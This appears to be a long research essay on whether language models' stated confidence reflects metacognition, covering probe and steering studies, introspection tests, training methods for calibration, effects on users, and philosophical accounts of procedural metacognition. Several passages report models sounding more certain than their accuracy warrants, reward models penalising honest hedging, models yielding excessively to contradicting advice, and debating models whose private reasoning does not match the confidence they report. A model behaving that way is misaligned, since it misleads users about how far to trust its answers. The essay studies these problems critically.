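Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token right after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether Gemma would later withhold the answer (AUROC 0.94), and the other predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.66). The probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the activations seem to carry the two kinds of information separately. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

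The probe for the later decision did much better than a combination of stated and log-probability confidence, which reached an AUROC of about 0.82. The probe's performance also depended on the answer, since a probe at the end of the question, before the answer, reached only 0.68.

Kumaran concludes that after answering, Gemma is in a state of readiness to commit, and that its stated confidence partially reports this state. However, we should expect a probe to predict whether Gemma will show an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Gemma itself computes whether to show the answer, and the software always took its most probable choice, so the decision followed entirely from the prompt, which repeated the same question and answer. Whether the answer is right depends on facts that Gemma may not know, and a probe can't find in the activations what Gemma doesn't know. Activations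 that predict a decision also may not contain the decision itself, but only the features from which Gemma later computes it.

Steering gives more direct evidence. In the earlier abstention study, the steering direction may have partly represented a tendency to abstain, because it came from a task that allowed abstaining. Kumaran took his directions from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain. One direction separated answers with high stated confidence from those with low, and the other did the same for log-probability confidence. He then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other.

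Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence in the second phase made it abstain more, even after the part shared with log-probability confidence was removed. Steering it towards high stated confidence made it abstain only slightly less, perhaps because it was withholding only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Steering along the direction specific to log-probability confidence also changed abstention. So Gemma's activations contain a signal that tracks its stated confidence, differs from log-probability confidence and influences whether it shows an answer. Kumaran compared steering with no steering, not with steering in random directions of the same size, so general disruption could explain part of the increase in abstention, though it wouldn't readily explain the decrease.

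### Committing is telling someone

In these experiments, the model commits to an answer by showing it to a user. The user is fictitious, but the prompt mentions one, and both the rating and the decision concern what the model tells somebody, so the outcome is an act of communication. Kumaran modelled the task on the rat's wait, but the rat stakes its own time and has no audience.

Shea and colleagues distinguish control within one agent from control shared between agents, and Kumaran's result fits either. The model may have a private signal about how far to rely on its answer, which it uses in its own work and which also shapes what it shows the user. Or it may have learned from human writing that people who sound hesitant also tend to hold back their answers. It would then hedge and abstain on the same questions without using any such signal in its own work. In either case, the ratings would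 match the abstentions and the steering results would be the same.

A better experiment would keep the first phase and change only what the model decides in the second. In a public version, it would decide whether to show its answer to a user, as before. In a private version, it would need the answer for a longer calculation of its own. For example, having named the year of a battle, it might have to work out how long before a certain treaty the battle took place. It could first spend one of a few searches on checking the year. Nobody would see the year or the search, and only the final result would count. The same formula gives a gap for each version:

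gap(public) = AUROC(abstaining) − AUROC(correctness)

gap(private) = AUROC(checking) − AUROC(correctness)

The AUROC for correctness is the same in both versions because the answers and ratings are the same. A similar gap in both would suggest that stated confidence draws on a signal the model also uses for its own work. If the gap disappeared in the private version, that would suggest that stated confidence reflects what the model will tell people. Steering would be a stronger test. If steering along the direction specific to stated confidence changed which answers the model showed but not which ones it checked, that would be strong evidence that stated confidence is a public commitment.

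Friedemann and colleagues used a similar design with people, and the option of a second look revealed a private confidence that differed from the one people reported. One difficulty with models is that several in the abstention and help-seeking studies responded badly to penalties, and a model that checks everything or nothing would show no gap of either kind. The number of searches would have to be small enough that the model must choose what to check. The task itself should also make those choices private, because a model may not act on an assurance that nobody is reading.

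The two kinds of decision may differ. In Ackerman's game, models' choices to answer or delegate mostly followed their answer probabilities more closely than their stated confidence. But that game differs from Kumaran's task in many other ways, and delegating to a teammate is not really private either.

### Rating a text or rating oneself

In both studies, the model rated its answer in a new call, and the prompt described the answer as one the model had "previously provided". A sceptic could object that the model is judging the answer as it would judge someone else's. In Fleming's terms, the rating would then express certainty rather than confidence.

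Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues have a partial reply based on how language models work. A model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so a model that reads exactly what it wrote, after exactly the same prompt, has the same activations as when it wrote it. Rereading is therefore as good as remembering for the model, whereas Anna doesn't return to her earlier state of mind when she rereads an old exam paper.

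That only holds if all the earlier text is the same, and in their experiment it wasn't. Gemma first answered a prompt that began with the instructions for rating confidence, but in the second pass those instructions came after the answer. The ratings from the two passes correlated at 0.63, so they agreed to a fair extent, but the second pass didn't simply reproduce the first rating.

More importantly, the same activations don't guarantee that the rating is about the model. A network that reads a question and an answer will represent how well they fit together, whoever wrote the answer. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model answers that another model of similar skill wrote, labelled as its own. If it rated them the same way as its own answers, it would be judging the text.

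It would be more informative to do the reverse and have a second model rate Gemma's answers, then check whether its ratings predict Gemma's errors and abstentions as well as Gemma's own ratings do. If they did, Gemma's stated confidence would contain no information that an outside reader couldn't supply. Kumaran controlled for how hard each SimpleQA question was for GPT-4o, and this hardly changed the results. But the difficulty of a question isn't the same as how plausible a particular answer looks to another reader.

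### Tests of introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, turn this kind of objection into two requirements for showing that a model can report on its own internal states. The first, privileged access, is that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model must form a representation of its own task-related representations, not merely use them. They illustrate the difference with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could be very accurate, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

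They applied these requirements to two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. Neither involves confidence ratings. In the first kind, researchers group texts by the activations they produce in a model, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new texts. Li Ji-An and colleagues had found that models did this better than chance and concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

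Singh and colleagues tested whether a model could infer the labels from the texts alone. The original texts described actions, some of them unethical, and the activations partly reflected this, so a model could do the task by learning to recognise unethical actions. When the researchers shuffled the texts' labels before fitting the direction that defined the groups, the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the texts, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the larger group. For groups based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, a simple classifier did at least as well as the models, using only the input before any layer had processed it.

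They found the same in an experiment on conflicts between what a model learned in training and what the prompt tells it, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the conflicts into three groups by how strongly each model's layers favoured the learned fact, then asked the model to predict the group. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", was right 55%.

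In the second kind of experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic steered Claude models towards a concept and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes detected it, and rarely reported one when there was none. This meets the requirement of privileged access, because the steering doesn't appear in the text. But a model could succeed just by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without steering, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept.

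Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been changed. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for interference through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models lack the ability.

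The failure on the prompt trials is less damaging than it may appear, because a prompt about an obsession does change the model's activations. A model that reports something unusual there may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also note that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do, which is a weaker claim than the one Singh and colleagues' second requirement tests. They had no access to the Claude models Lindsey studied, so their results concern other models.

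The requirement that matters for stated confidence is privileged access. Activations after the answer explain 38% of the variation in Gemma's ratings beyond what the answer's token probabilities explain, but this doesn't show privileged access. Testing for it requires a comparison with a reader, human or machine, who sees the same question and answer but not Gemma's activations.

Singh and colleagues' second requirement, that a system represent its own representations, is stricter than anything in Shea and colleagues' definition of metacognition. Under that definition, a signal qualifies if it represents how reliable an answer is and changes what the model does with the answer, even if the model never represents the signal as its own. A rat's confidence would fail Singh and colleagues' requirement unless someone showed that the rat represents its own representations, and explaining why the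 rat waits doesn't require that.

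## How do models learn to state confidence, and does it help users?

A language model first learns to predict human writing, then to write replies that people prefer, and sometimes gets extra training on its confidence statements. Each stage can teach the model to write "I'm 90% sure" for a different reason, and only some of those reasons make the statement useful to a reader.

### Learning how people express certainty

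Predicting text teaches a model what expressions of certainty mean to people. Steyvers and Peters cite a study in which language models translated between these expressions and numerical probabilities much as people do on average. But a model that has learned that "almost certainly" means about 95% may still be wrong half the time when it uses the phrase for its own answers.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find which training texts shape a model's stated confidence. They used models whose training data is public, including three OLMo models. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was right. They searched the training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's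 reply. If a model bases its confidence on what it has read about the subject, the first ten texts should have had more influence than the second ten.

Xia and colleagues estimated a text's influence by calculating which small changes to the model would make that text more probable, and which would make the model's own exchange about the question more probable. If the two sets of changes are similar, training on the text probably pushed the model towards that exchange. They then compared every text about the subject with every text in the other group, giving 100 pairs per question. By their ratios, the texts about the subject had more influence in about 44% of pairs for the largest OLMo model, and in 59% and 54% for the two smaller ones. They conclude that the largest model may copy the language of certainty without basing it on the content.

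The evidence for this is weak. All three figures are fairly close to half, and searching by shared words misses texts that discuss the same subject in other terms. The ratio for the largest model also hardly changed (0.75 instead of 0.78) when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation. If the result is nearly the same without the confidence statement, it may do little to explain why the model gave one number and not another, though the researchers take the similarity as a sign that the method is robust.

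### Rewards for sounding sure

After learning to predict text, a model usually gets further training on human preferences. People compare two replies and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that this stage discourages doubt. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models in public use in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When the prompt didn't mention certainty, only 5% of the answers indicated how certain the model was. When the prompt asked for this, 65% did. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and 25% for random guessing. The phrases therefore carried some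 information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of this overconfidence in base models, trained assistants, reward models and the human ratings. They identified training on human preferences as a key cause and found that the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that ranked first in a standard comparison of reward models. Each model scored right and wrong answers to the same questions, both stated directly and with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added. In their view, a good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged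 wrong ones. They also picked the right answer less often when it was hedged, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

A model that learns from such scores loses reward for admitting doubt, even when its answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues largely removed this bias by finding the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and direct answers, then removing that component before the reward model gave its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. The bias had apparently hidden information the reward models had about their own likely errors. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias remains in a finished assistant, because other kinds of training also shape the assistant's behaviour.

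Tests can have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common evaluations of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Developers who pick the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. A penalty for wrong answers should discourage guessing, but in the earlier experiment on penalties, models answered almost everything even when the penalty was large. Announcing a penalty in a prompt may do little if the model was never penalized for wrong answers in training.

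Developers' published guidelines set a different standard. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used the same order without "no answer", but all five of their reward models ranked confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has.

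OpenAI's ranking concerns whether the answer is right, while Anthropic's wording also concerns whether the statement matches the model's own confidence. If a model is sure of a wrong answer and states it confidently, the statement matches its confidence but the answer is still wrong.

### What should the number match?

Suppose a model gives the same year for a battle in nine out of ten attempts, and that answers it gives this consistently are right 60% of the time. It should state about 90% confidence if the goal is to report its own uncertainty, and 60% if the goal is to match its accuracy. If the goal is to help Anna, a user writing an essay, decide whether to look the year up, the best number depends on her. If she treats anything above 50% as settled, and a wrong date would ruin her essay, a lower number might serve her better.

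Developers can train a model towards any of these, and the methods differ in which they choose.

### Training on accuracy

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired output. They asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each question ten times and measured the model's consistency, the share of its replies that agreed with the most common one. They checked how often answers at each level of consistency were right. If answers that came up eight times in ten were right only 35% of the time, the training examples stated a confidence of about 0.35 for those answers. They added a small random amount to each stated confidence so that the model wouldn't memorise a few values.

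The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets of questions. It had never trained on the other three, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
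| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy on the questions barely changed, so the gains came from changes in its confidence statements. The gains were much smaller on the new subjects, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse.

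Before training, the model stated about 85% to 95% confidence for nearly everything. For the first three sets, the researchers had removed many of the questions it always answered the same way. This left harder questions, so its calibration error was higher than it would be on a typical set. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from learning that these questions are hard. That can't explain the higher AUROC, because lowering every confidence score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

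The researchers also trained a version to state its consistency without converting it to accuracy. It separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, but its calibration error on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.04. So all the information about which answers to trust came from the model's own consistency, and the conversion to accuracy only set the scale of the stated confidence.

In a second task, the models saw two questions and had to pick the one they were more likely to get right. Training on numerical confidence didn't improve these comparisons, or vice versa, and Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks together helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but it left Llama worse at comparing questions from new subjects than training on comparisons alone did.

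A person who says she is 80% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another can usually also say which she trusts more. This fits Shea and colleagues' view that explicit metacognition makes a signal available for many purposes. The fine-tuned models behaved more as if they had learned to report confidence separately for each task. They may have a common internal signal, though, and training may only have taught them a different way of reading it for each task.

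Fine-tuning tells the model what number to write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own number, and training makes statements that earn a high reward more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine rewards such as

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gains a point for being right and pays the Brier penalty for its confidence. If it is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, the penalty averages 0.24 when it says 60%, 0.33 when it says 90% and 0.40 when it says 100%. So it earns most by stating its true chance of being right.

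Training can reinforce a confidence number only if the model sometimes produces it. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three models and found that the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers, and gave high numbers to wrong answers too. In their simplified model of training, the push towards a number equals the probability of stating it times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward.

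Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question, but says 95% in 98 out of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. The expected penalty is 0.63 for saying 95% and 0.21 for saying 30%. The push towards 30% is the probability of saying it times the gap between its penalty and the model's average penalty, which is 0.02 × 0.414, or about 0.008. If the model had started out saying each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.211, or about 0.106, about 13 times as strong. A model that almost never expresses doubt therefore learns to do so very slowly, even when doing so would lower its penalty.

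When Wang and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B with this reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its average confidence became more accurate, but it got no better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they first fine-tune the model so that it starts the reinforcement learning with a wider range of confidence levels. They take 50 of the model's answers to each question. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. Because 61% of the targets would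 otherwise be 0 or 1, they choose training examples so that every target value comes up equally often. They train the model on the confidence statements for both right and wrong answers, but on the reasoning only for right ones, so that it can learn to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

With this preparation, five reinforcement learning methods improved calibration and discrimination on 16 sets of questions, at about the same accuracy. A model could earn part of the reward by learning which subjects are hard. But that isn't enough for the part of the target that depends on the individual answer, because difficulty alone can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

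### Training on the model's own uncertainty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to state the confidence they have, whether or not that confidence is justified. They call this faithful calibration. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sample several replies and check how consistent the replies are.

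During training, the model writes a reply with a confidence score for each sentence, and a sentence counts as faithful if its score is close to the sampled estimate. The reward is mainly for faithfulness, with smaller components for the correctness of the reply, the match between confidence and accuracy, and the format.

The researchers then add a step in which the model predicts how faithful its scores were. Suppose four of the five sentences in a reply were faithful, so the true value is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.9, its self-judgement score is *Z* = 1 − (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.99. If it predicts 0.2, *Z* is 0.64. When a reply is more faithful than the average of the replies sampled with it, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, which is 1.99 in the first case and 1.64 in the second. The model therefore learns most from faithful replies whose faithfulness it judged accurately.

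The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions from one set and tested them on ten sets, scoring faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. Reinforcement learning without the self-judgement step reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, so that step added 0.07 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make them more faithful.

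The weakness of this target is that models can be consistently wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and drew three extra replies to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra replies supported the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, two of them with unanimous support. A perfectly faithful model would honestly tell Anna it was nearly certain of these answers, and she would still end up with the wrong answer.

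In the same experiment, the confidence that the models stated with their answers separated right from wrong with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement among the samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. If these models had learned to report their consistency instead, their statements would have become less useful for spotting errors. The experiment is small, and three extra replies give only a crude measure of consistency, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's sampled answers are always a better guide to its errors than its stated confidence.

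### Training for a listener

None of these rewards depends on what a reader does with the number. Steyvers and Peters describe a 2024 study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that fine-tuned models by rewarding them for accurately conveying their uncertainty to a listener. The training made the models' expressed confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to the purpose that Shea and colleagues give explicit metacognition, because the statement succeeds only if someone else interprets it correctly. But the model learns to inform the listener it trains with, so the training may transfer poorly if real users react to hedges differently.

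Liu and colleagues adapt replies to their audience in a separate step after training. Another language model rewrites each reply, replacing its confidence scores with phrases that people associate with those scores and adjusting the wording to the subject, style and intended readers. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier method in 95% to 98% of comparisons, for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. The judges were comparing texts, so these figures don't show whether people who read the rewritten replies will rely on the right answers and check the wrong ones.

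The arrangement also separates the confidence from the words that express it. The model that chooses "it's likely that" receives only the answering model's score, not its activations. By the access test used earlier, the two models are separate agents, and the score is a report from one to the other.

### Does the statement change with the audience?

People report more confidence when they make decisions with a confident partner. A language model might also adjust its reported confidence to its reader, but the wording of a prompt can change the number too. Meyer and colleagues had models rate the same answers again, using prompts that were worded differently but meant the same thing. The ratings moved by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a model reported 80% confidence to a reader described as an expert and 75% to one described as a novice,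 the wording of the two descriptions might explain the difference. A test of how politeness affects confidence would have the same problem, because polite and blunt requests use different words.

In a 2025 study, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview answer a question, receive advice from another model and then answer again. When the models could see their first answer, they became more confident in it and were less willing to change it. However, all of them gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

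The models changed their answers as well as their tone. An objection is evidence, so a model should become somewhat less sure after one, but the models respond too strongly. Training on preferences could contribute to this, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models still favour replies that agree with the user. Training on such scores would reward a model for giving way when a user objects, whether or not the user is right. Removing a single direction from the activations, which worked for the bias against hedging, did not reliably fix the bias towards agreement.

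### What users do with it

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to expressions of confidence by asking them to imagine a game in which an AI agent answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. In one version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. When those words expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the words expressed certainty, and also when the reply began plainly, with words such as "The answer is".

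People therefore treat a plain answer much like a claim to be certain. In the same study, 95% of the models' answers to ordinary prompts contained no expression of confidence, so models can make users overconfident without ever saying they are sure.

In a longer version, participants saw Marvin's full answers for 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would have earned zero. One group saw five confidently wrong answers in the first 20 questions. They scored lower than people whose Marvin was well calibrated, and were still behind in the later rounds, when Marvin's expressions of confidence were accurate again. Presumably they no longer trusted Marvin's confident answers,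 even when the confidence was justified.

The groups were small, and the researchers had chosen questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly. Someone who knows the subject can also judge the answer itself. Steyvers and Peters suggest that superficial features of a reply, such as its length or lack of hedges, may influence people without expertise especially easily.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and other colleagues compared how confident a model was in its answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading its explanations. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved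 closer to the model's, and they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

This is the best evidence here that stated confidence can help users, but the researchers, not the model, matched the words to the signal. Users who read a model's ordinary replies get this benefit only if training has taught the model to do the same.

### Models that exchange confidence

Models that work together can also tell each other how sure they are. As with people, this should help only if the partners' reports separate right answers from wrong ones. An experiment by Prasad and Nguyen, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models, suggests how it could go wrong. Models debated each other over several turns in a zero-sum contest and assessed their own position as the debate went on.

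The models were overconfident at the start and grew surer as the debate continued. Opponents also reported confidence levels that couldn't both be justified, since two debaters can't each have, say, a 75% chance of winning the same debate. The bias persisted when models debated themselves, and their private reasoning didn't always match the confidence they reported.

Bang looked for a similar arms race in human pairs and didn't find one. His participants wanted the joint answer to be right, whereas a debater has to defend one side, so models that share a goal may exaggerate less. But if two models that go with the more confident partner's answer had both inflated their confidence to 95%, they would have to settle disagreements by chance, as two people who both exaggerate do.

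A program can also make the decision, which avoids the influence of tone and length. In model routing, software chooses which of several models should answer a question, for example by passing it to a stronger model when a smaller one states low confidence. Wang and colleagues report that their fine-tuning step improved routing as well as calibration. In the earlier trivia experiment, a program chose between a model's own answer and a larger model's, and it did no better with stated confidence than with each model's average accuracy alone. Confidence on individual questions improves routing only when it distinguishes the questions that should be passed on from those that should not.

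## What follows if a confidence statement is read procedurally?

Developers who train a model's confidence statements usually treat "I'm 90% sure" as a measurement of something, such as how often the model is right or how often it gives the same answer. The statement might instead be part of how the speaker decides how far to rely on an answer. This procedural reading draws on the work of Joëlle Proust, who studies how people and animals evaluate their own thinking without putting it into words. Applying her account to sentences, especially those from a language model, stretches it beyond the cases she discusses.

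### Evaluating without describing

Suppose Anna feels that she knows an actor's name but can't recall it. In the Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?* (2016), Proust asks how Anna could tell whether to keep trying. She can't look into her memory and see the name, because then she would have it. People can also have a strong feeling of knowing based on incorrect partial information.

Anna might instead infer what she believes from other evidence about herself, but this wouldn't tell her whether the belief is any good. If she works out that she believes a treaty was signed in 1713, she has learned about her own mind, not about the treaty. A reader's comment under the Brains Blog's *Metacognition* (2016) traces this argument to Proust's 2013 book, where Proust says that such self-knowledge may only echo the original judgement.

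Proust argues that signs during the search help predict how it will end. These include how much comes to mind, how much effort the search takes, and whether the activity of the neurons involved becomes coherent. The brain learns from past attempts which signs go with success. Proust calls this the vehicle theory because the brain evaluates the process that carries a thought rather than the thought's content.

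The result is a feeling, such as the sense that the name is on the tip of Anna's tongue, which moves her to keep searching or give up. Proust thinks a feeling does this better than a statement would, because it comes in degrees and is pleasant or unpleasant. Anna can therefore weigh it against her other reasons for acting, such as a train she has to catch. Proust proposes in *The Representational Structure of Feelings* that all feelings have a special format of this kind, which doesn't use concepts.

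Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this procedural metacognition and contrasts it with conceptual metacognition, which relies on beliefs and theories about oneself. Anna uses the conceptual kind if she decides not to search because she has always been bad with names. She needs no concept of memory, belief or self to use the procedural kind.

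Proust describes an experiment she ran with two colleagues in which the two kinds seem to occur separately. Children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, and later picked the right object out of four. They then rated their confidence by choosing one of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but when they had remembered correctly, they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence. Their gaze evidently reflected something that their ratings did not. The children didn't use this information for anything, however, so the experiment is better evidence of monitoring than of control.

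A creature can also respond to poor information without evaluating itself. A novelist commenting on Proust's post asked whether darkness is metacognitive, since it makes people more careful. Proust replied on the Brains Blog that someone who turns on the light because the room is dark is only responding to the room, but she is engaged in metacognition if she tries to make out a shape and doubts that she has seen it correctly. Similarly, a language model that hedges on every question about drug doses is responding to the topic, whereas one that hedges because its recall of a particular dose is uncertain is evaluating its own activity.

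### Is the signal about oneself?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects this account on two grounds. One is his argument, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), that the faculty people use to read other minds also supplies all their knowledge of their own beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. On his view, Anna finds out that she doubts a date by interpreting evidence, much as Ben would find out about her doubt. According to *The Opacity of Mind*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he sees no difference in principle between these two ways of finding out. If he is right, a creature that can't read minds can't know that it is unsure.

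This conflicts with Proust's account less than it may seem to. She claims that a monkey evaluates its own activity and acts on the result, not that it knows it is unsure. *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, an early statement of her position, adds that species able to think about minds can redescribe such evaluations in mental terms.

Carruthers also objects that the monkey's signal isn't about its own cognition. In 2012 he and a colleague suggested that an unsure animal may feel bad about the reward it is likely to miss, not about the chance that its answer is wrong. He later proposed that curiosity and uncertainty work like questions about the world. An animal that wonders what kind of bird it sees only has to think about the bird. Carruthers adds that applying the word "metacognition" to any process that responds to a gap in knowledge would trivialise it, because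 many ordinary systems, such as the one that guides movement, also predict and correct their own performance.

To show that monkeys combine reward with uncertainty, Proust cites an experiment in which they sorted displays as sparse or dense and earned a token for each right answer. An error wiped out all the tokens they had collected. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, which caused a delay, but they still had to answer. They tended to cash in when they were uncertain. But a monkey that only sensed it was about to lose its tokens would do the same, so the experiment doesn't refute Carruthers.

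A better reply uses a point that Carruthers accepts. Animals will choose an option that signals a few seconds early whether food is coming, even though it makes food no more likely and reduces the amount. They seem to value the information for its own sake. Proust argues that a curious animal must then be able to tell how large the gap in its information is. If Carruthers's theory explained how animals do this, it might be describing procedural metacognition under another name.

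Proust answers the charge of triviality by arguing that automatic systems drive behaviour directly, whereas procedural metacognition produces conscious feelings that an agent can follow or ignore. Her account excludes the automatic weighting of sight against touch, which Shea and colleagues count as metacognition if it depends on a representation of reliability.

The psychologist Josef Perner has raised the subtler objection that a monkey that opts out may only be judging that the task is hard. "This is hard" depends partly on the speaker, but so does "this room is hot", which we wouldn't normally call a statement about one's own mind. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, thinks Proust's 2013 book leaves this objection unanswered.

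Langland-Hassan accepts that the judgement is about the task and explains how it can lead to self-knowledge. Philosophers have proposed that Anna can find out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. He suggests a similar rule for ignorance: if a question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer. What matters is how difficult Anna finds the question when she tries it, not how hard it is for people in general. She can then conclude "I don't know" by attending to the question. The monkey can also judge the task difficult, but only Anna can use that judgement to describe herself as not knowing.

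Part of the dispute is about the word "metacognition", as Proust says. But she and Langland-Hassan both accept that a signal can guide how a person deals with a task without describing that person's mind. A confidence statement might express such a signal.

### Three readings of "I'm 90% sure"

Suppose Anna tells Ben, "I'm 90% sure the last train leaves at eleven." If this is a description of her own state, it is accurate when she really is 90% sure, even if the train leaves at another time, and faulty if she is lying or has misjudged her own mind. Ben can infer something about Anna from it, but to infer anything about the train, he also needs to know how often she is right when she is that sure.

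If the statement is an evaluation, it expresses how far Anna is ready to rely on the train leaving at eleven. She may be willing to order another coffee at ten but not to turn down a lift home. The statement is apt if this readiness suits her chances of being right and what she stands to lose, and faulty if it leaves her too ready to act or too hesitant. Ben may infer from it what she is likely to do, but he may infer that the train leaves at eleven only to the extent that her readiness to rely on such memories has proved justified.

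The statement may also be a public commitment. The philosopher J. O. Urmson provided an early basis for this reading in *Parenthetical Verbs* (1952), which notes that verbs such as "believe" and "suppose" can move around a sentence, as in "The last train, I believe, leaves at eleven." The sentence is about the train, and Urmson argued that "I believe" is there to show the listener how much to rely on the rest, not to report what is going on in the speaker's mind. Someone who simply says that the train leaves at eleven implies that this is true, and adding "I believe" weakens that claim.

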